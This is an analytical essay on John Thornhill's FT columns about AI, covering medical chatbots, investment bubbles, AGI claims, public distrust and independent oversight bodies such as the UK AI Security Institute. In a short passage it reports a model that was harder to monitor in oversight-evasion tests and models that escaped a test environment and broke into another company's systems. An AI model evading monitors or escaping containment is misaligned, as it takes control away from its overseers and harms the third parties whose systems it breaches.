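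Thornhill's headline presents the users as the gremlins. That is fairer for diagnosis than for deciding what to do next, which the models did badly even on their own. GPT-4o, the best of the three, recommended the right action only 64.7 per cent of the time, according to Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University*.

The study is a strong argument for testing models with real users. Developers often have a second chatbot play the patient, but the models did much better with simulated patients than with real people. A high score in such a test, or in a medical exam, is evidence of a model's medical knowledge, but a health service also needs to know what patients will do after talking to it. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compared the gap between test results and real use to the one between drugs that work in a test tube and drugs that work in people. Mahdi wanted something like clinical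 trials for AI systems, as Carissa Véliz had in Thornhill's column of September 2022. His own study was close to a clinical trial, but the models were already available to the public.

The participants were not ill, and people with a real headache may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The three models are also old. Newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient has forgotten to mention, but only another trial with people can establish that. Higher scores on written cases would not be enough evidence, because the three models already identified the condition in nearly every case when they worked alone.

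### Two bubbles at once

Thornhill discussed the money behind AI in *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025), published on 16 October. The IMF, the Bank of England and several large banks had warned that share valuations were surging to levels not seen since the dotcom crash 25 years earlier. Technology investors replied that there are good bubbles and bad ones. In an industrial bubble, too much money goes into building something useful, such as a railway or power grid, which remains after some of the investors go bust. A speculative bubble pushes up the price of financial assets and may leave nothing behind. Thornhill thought AI was probably in both kinds of bubble.

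Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the case for the good bubble to Thornhill at a summit run by Sifted, the site Thornhill founded. Schmidt said that a company that attained AGI and then superintelligence would probably be worth more than any other company in history. The reasoning resembles Nick Bostrom's about extinction, since a large enough prize justifies a bet at long odds. But Schmidt assumes that the winner keeps the prize. If several companies reached AGI within months of each other, competition would push prices down, and most of the benefit would go to their customers. Schmidt also said that the investors were "not stupid" and would not take the risk without expecting enormous returns, but plenty of clever people lost money on telecoms networks in the 1990s.

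As evidence of the speculative bubble, Thornhill cited OpenAI, which was valued at $500bn and on course to burn $8.5bn of cash that year, and the data company Palantir, whose shares traded at 225 times its forecast annual earnings. Palantir's earnings would have to grow ninefold to bring that multiple down to 25 at the same share price. Even Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, thought that AI would transform the economy and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money".

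Thornhill used the scientist and entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram to support both parts of his argument. Asked at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences whether AI was in a bubble, Wolfram answered "obviously yes", and he dismissed AGI as "a meaningless thing". Yet he also thought that AI could transform scientific discovery, and said he had been living the "AI dream" for 40 years. The two views are compatible, because shares in a technology can be overpriced even if it is as important as its admirers think.

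The column's best evidence weakens the case for the good bubble. Thornhill cited an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI-related capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as Nvidia's chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. For every $100 invested, the owner therefore has to earn about $11 a year to replace $33 of short-lived assets, before paying for electricity or staff. Railway track that cost $33 and lasted 30 years would require $1.10 a year. A crash would still leave behind the buildings and power connections, but the chips would soon be out of date.

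### The doubts in 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked if this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean a marketing term. According to Information Age, Altman himself had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term.

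Researchers are no closer to agreeing on a definition of AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Astra scored very highly on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of adaptability, and the foundation saw meaningful progress but did not call the model AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose conversation with LaMDA opened Thornhill's column of September 2022, thinks that AGI arrived years ago. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and ability are separate things. The first large language models were general but not very good, while a pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow area. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.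 Their disagreement supports the description of AGI as "indefinable".

Doubts about the models' future abilities have held up much less well. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run yet, and the model can lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. It also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and set new records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, as Fried reported. This does not strictly refute the AAAI respondents, who were asked about AGI, but anyone who took their answer to mean that progress would soon stall was wrong.

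The bubble argument is harder to settle. The AI laboratories' revenue has grown very fast since October 2025, so customers are willing to pay. But spending has grown too, and Thornhill asked whether income would catch up before the chips wore out. Nvidia's sales don't show whether it will, because they measure what AI companies and their suppliers spend. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was praising a customer when he announced that "AGI has arrived" with Astra.

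The description "unfathomable" looks more accurate now than it did in 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious. At the Southampton conference, Kay had repeated the computer scientist Butler Lampson's advice to start the genies off in bottles and keep them there. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

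## 2026: public distrust and independent oversight

Thornhill probably wrote two FT columns from spring 2026 that return to his old question of who should control the AI laboratories: *AI has an Awful Image problem* (16 April) and *AI desperately needs more adult supervision* (14 May). Neither has a confirmed byline. The Irish Times reprint of the first, *AI has an awful image problem*, ends with an FT copyright line, and a summary of the second on AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, calls its author only "the writer". Both columns are attributed to Thornhill here because they resemble his signed work. The April column bases much of its argument on interviews with two industry leaders, as his columns often do, and the May column calls for independent institutions to restrain the laboratories, as he did in March 2023. These similarities don't rule out another FT writer.

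### Experts and everyone else

The April column starts with a gap reported in Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of the field. Among AI experts, 73 per cent think the technology will have a positive impact on people's jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the American public. According to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), Stanford released the 423-page report, which covers developments in 2025, three days before the column.

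The two percentages appear to be older than that. They match a pair that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, from surveys it ran in the second half of 2024. Pew asked how AI would affect the way people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Someone could expect AI to make work both easier and scarcer, so the question is a poor measure of the fear of unemployment. The gap also doesn't show which side is right, because the experts know more about AI but many of them make a living from it.

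The column's other main figure comes from an NBC poll, in which AI had a net favourability of minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34. Net favourability is the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one, so the score could mean 28 per cent for and 72 per cent against, or 10 per cent for and 54 per cent against with the rest undecided. Either result is very bad for the industry. But the column calls these voters "the most alarmed", and the figure only shows that they dislike AI, which doesn't mean they fear it.

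Young people do have a reason to worry about work. Wombatech's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has a warning for AI companies*, a copy of a Times of India report, says the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 were entering the occupations most exposed to AI was about 14 per cent lower than before ChatGPT. That drop may have other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The report also says the labour economists Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson and David Autor have resisted sweeping forecasts of job losses.

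Thornhill blames some of the distrust on the industry's mixed message. AI executives promise cures for disease and an age of abundance, but also warn of lost jobs, cyber attacks, biological threats and human extinction. Distrust had led to violence. Police had arrested a 20-year-old man for throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and federal officials said he was carrying a document that warned of extinction.

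The two halves of the message are compatible, since a technology powerful enough to cure diseases might also help someone cause them. But they are hard to believe together because they come from people selling the product. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, told the FT in April that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that the industry should stop denying the disruption. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by 5 May he was changing his message. According to Fortune (2026), he denied in August that he had been too negative and complained that social media clips left out the hopeful parts of his essays.

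In his April column, Thornhill is unusually sympathetic to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He calls them "rational economic actors", because ordinary workers waited decades for a share of the industrial revolution's gains. A 40-year-old weaver had little reason to welcome a machine that might make his grandchildren richer. This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the headline. If the Luddites judged their interests correctly, AI has more than an image problem, and better publicity will not solve it.

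### What might change the debate

The column gives three reasons why opinion might shift. One is that AI is "an invention for inventing". James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, told the columnist that AI was "the industrial revolution plus the Enlightenment", and distinguished its effects on the "denominator" of productivity, the cost of production, from its effects on the "numerator", output. A company that makes $100 of goods at a cost of $50 can double its productivity by cutting the cost to $25, which probably means dismissing people, or by making $200 of goods with its existing staff. Manyika expects attention to move towards the second kind of gain. Both kinds look identical in a productivity statistic, though, and a company under pressure from its shareholders may find the first much easier.

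Another reason is that people are discovering the benefits for themselves. Generative AI had reached 53 per cent of the population within three years in the countries the AI Index covered. Some people use it because their employers insist, however, so the figure doesn't show whether they are glad of it. Thornhill also cites Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, who thinks AI could produce a "political superintelligence", meaning that citizens and officials could use AI to inform debate, test policies and improve government. This would depend on people trusting AI's answers, despite the distrust with which the column began.

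Under the same heading, the column forecasts that a more responsive regulatory regime is likely to develop in Washington, "improbable as it may seem today". As evidence, it cites the 145 AI-related bills that American states had passed by 2025 and a finding that Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than people in 29 other countries trust theirs. The bills are some evidence of demand for regulation, although a bill about AI may promote the technology as easily as restrain it. The lack of trust could make such a regime less likely, since voters who expect regulators to fail may not bother to ask for regulation.

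The last reason is economic growth. Amodei told Thornhill that for decades growth had been hard to achieve and redistribution relatively easy, and that AI might reverse this. Thornhill concludes that the logical answer would be a radical shift in taxation "from income to capital", which presumably means from wages to profits and wealth. Suppose a company pays a clerk $100, of which the state takes $30 in tax. If the company replaces the clerk with a program that costs $20 and pays 20 per cent tax on the $80 it saves, the state collects only $16 from the company, and the clerk may need state support.

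The case for the tax shift is strong if AI replaces a lot of paid work. But Amodei argued that redistribution would become the difficult part, and proposing a tax does not make it easier. Owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can relocate. Many of the profits would also go to a few American companies, so other countries would have to pay for displaced workers' welfare while barely being able to tax the AI that replaced them.

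Altman had suggested public wealth funds in a policy paper that month, along with four-day weeks and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. A fund that owned shares in the AI companies would receive part of their profits as dividends, rather than relying on taxes to collect it. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI policy in the US Senate, had been hearing such ideas since 2022 and complained that nobody had built the mechanisms for them, as Wombatech also reports.

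### Musk, Mythos and the case against self-regulation

In his May column, Thornhill moves from the public's distrust of AI companies to who should supervise them. According to AI Directory, he uses two events from that spring to argue that the companies cannot regulate themselves.

The first was Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which both men helped found. Musk told the jury that Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a for-profit business, by then valued at $850bn (Financial Times, *Elon Musk claims Sam Altman ‘stole a charity’ in OpenAI trial testimony*). But Musk runs xAI, a for-profit rival, and Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) pointed out that he was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while overlooking his own. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, suspected that a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

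Four days after the column appeared, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict strengthens the column's argument because it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. A private lawsuit can hold a laboratory to its promises only if someone has the standing, money and motive to sue, and does so in time. Here, that person was Musk, a competitor. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, concluded that AI safety cannot be one man's job.

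The second event was Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to a limited group of companies. Without human help, the model can find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including some that decades of human review had missed. Anthropic kept it from the public because the consequences "for economies, public safety and national security could be severe", in the company's words, quoted by The Spectator Australia.

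Anthropic regulated itself by giving up sales to avoid a danger it saw, but nothing obliged it to, and the next company with such a model might decide differently. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos in such work but still a big advance on earlier models. One laboratory's restraint delays the danger only until its rivals catch up. The column adds that the leading laboratories faced fewer restrictions than some everyday businesses.

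### An institute that can test but not stop

Thornhill did not want the state to control AI either. The FT's standfirst for his May column describes the challenge as building institutions "that protect us from tech companies and the state". A government that fully controlled the most capable models could use them to watch its citizens or attack other countries' computers, and its citizens would have little chance of finding out. The column cites the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the taskforce Ian Hogarth chaired in 2023, as an example of an institution that might help.

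AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for risks, in some cases before their release. It had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any other model it had tested. This independent test was useful because some people doubted Anthropic's claims. The Spectator Australia recounted suspicions that the company was exaggerating the model's powers to excite investors before a stock-market listing, or to gain leverage over the Trump administration. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. AISI's finding largely answered the charge that Anthropic had invented the danger, though it did not prove that the company's motives were pure.

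AISI is not a regulator, however. It sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them, and it cannot block a release. Anthropic had gained credibility from AISI's test in April. A few months later it released Claude Mythos 5.1, which has a restricted version with fewer safeguards for approved users. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* cites an FT report that AISI did not get to test the model before release.

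This falls short of the standard Thornhill set in March 2023, because AISI can audit a model only by invitation and cannot restrict its use. In the May column, he also wants bodies that can step in when needed. AISI is part of a government, so it is independent of the laboratories but not of the state, and he wants protection from both. At present AISI is too weak to be a threat, but if Parliament gave it the power to stop a release, ministers might be tempted to use that power for their own ends.

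A law could reduce this danger by setting in advance what the institute tests for and how long the tests may take, and by letting a company appeal to a court. Medicines regulators already work roughly this way. They can refuse to license a drug, but a health minister cannot ban one just because its maker has criticised the government. Amodei has said he wants AI regulated much like cars and planes.

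In August he also supported a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as Fortune reported. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency. The firms it oversees fund it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. Such a body would have the power that AISI lacks and would be somewhat independent of ministers. The risk is that the AI industry, which has only a handful of important companies, would come to dominate it.

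Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Britain may well have better testers, but even a much stronger British institute could only keep a model out of Britain, and the companies that matter most are American.

### What Washington did

The April forecast of more responsive federal regulation was half right. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to test new models for safety and share the results. Mythos changed the mood, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House opposed on security grounds Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. The Future of Life Institute's *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster* noted that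 Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch". Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed to give officials early access to new models.

The formal result was a modest executive order at the start of June. It directed agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to invite developers to share their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 3, 2026* (2026) records that sharing was voluntary and that the order ruled out mandatory licensing.

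The government was much more forceful when it acted without general rules. In mid-June the FT's editorial board criticised the White House's "capricious controls on Anthropic" and its opaque approach. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Washington responded to the danger largely by putting pressure on one company. The fear of state power expressed in the May column proved better founded than the hope for a regulatory regime expressed in April.

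### The laboratories ask for a brake

Over the summer some laboratories began to say that development was going too fast. None of the Financial Times columns on these appeals has a confirmed Thornhill byline. One of them, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, quoted a post in which Anthropic described a trend towards systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic thought that slowing the technology down, if possible, "would likely be a good thing". In September *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

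These statements carry more weight than the pause letter of 2023 did, because they come from companies that would lose money by slowing down. But they are also easy to make, since each company can sincerely want a slowdown and still wait for the others to begin. To go first, a laboratory would need to know that its rivals were slowing too. AISI's tests could not establish that, because they measure what a model can do once it exists. Inspectors would have to see how much computing power each company was using and what it was training, including in China. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, but such talks are still far from allowing foreign inspectors into data centres.
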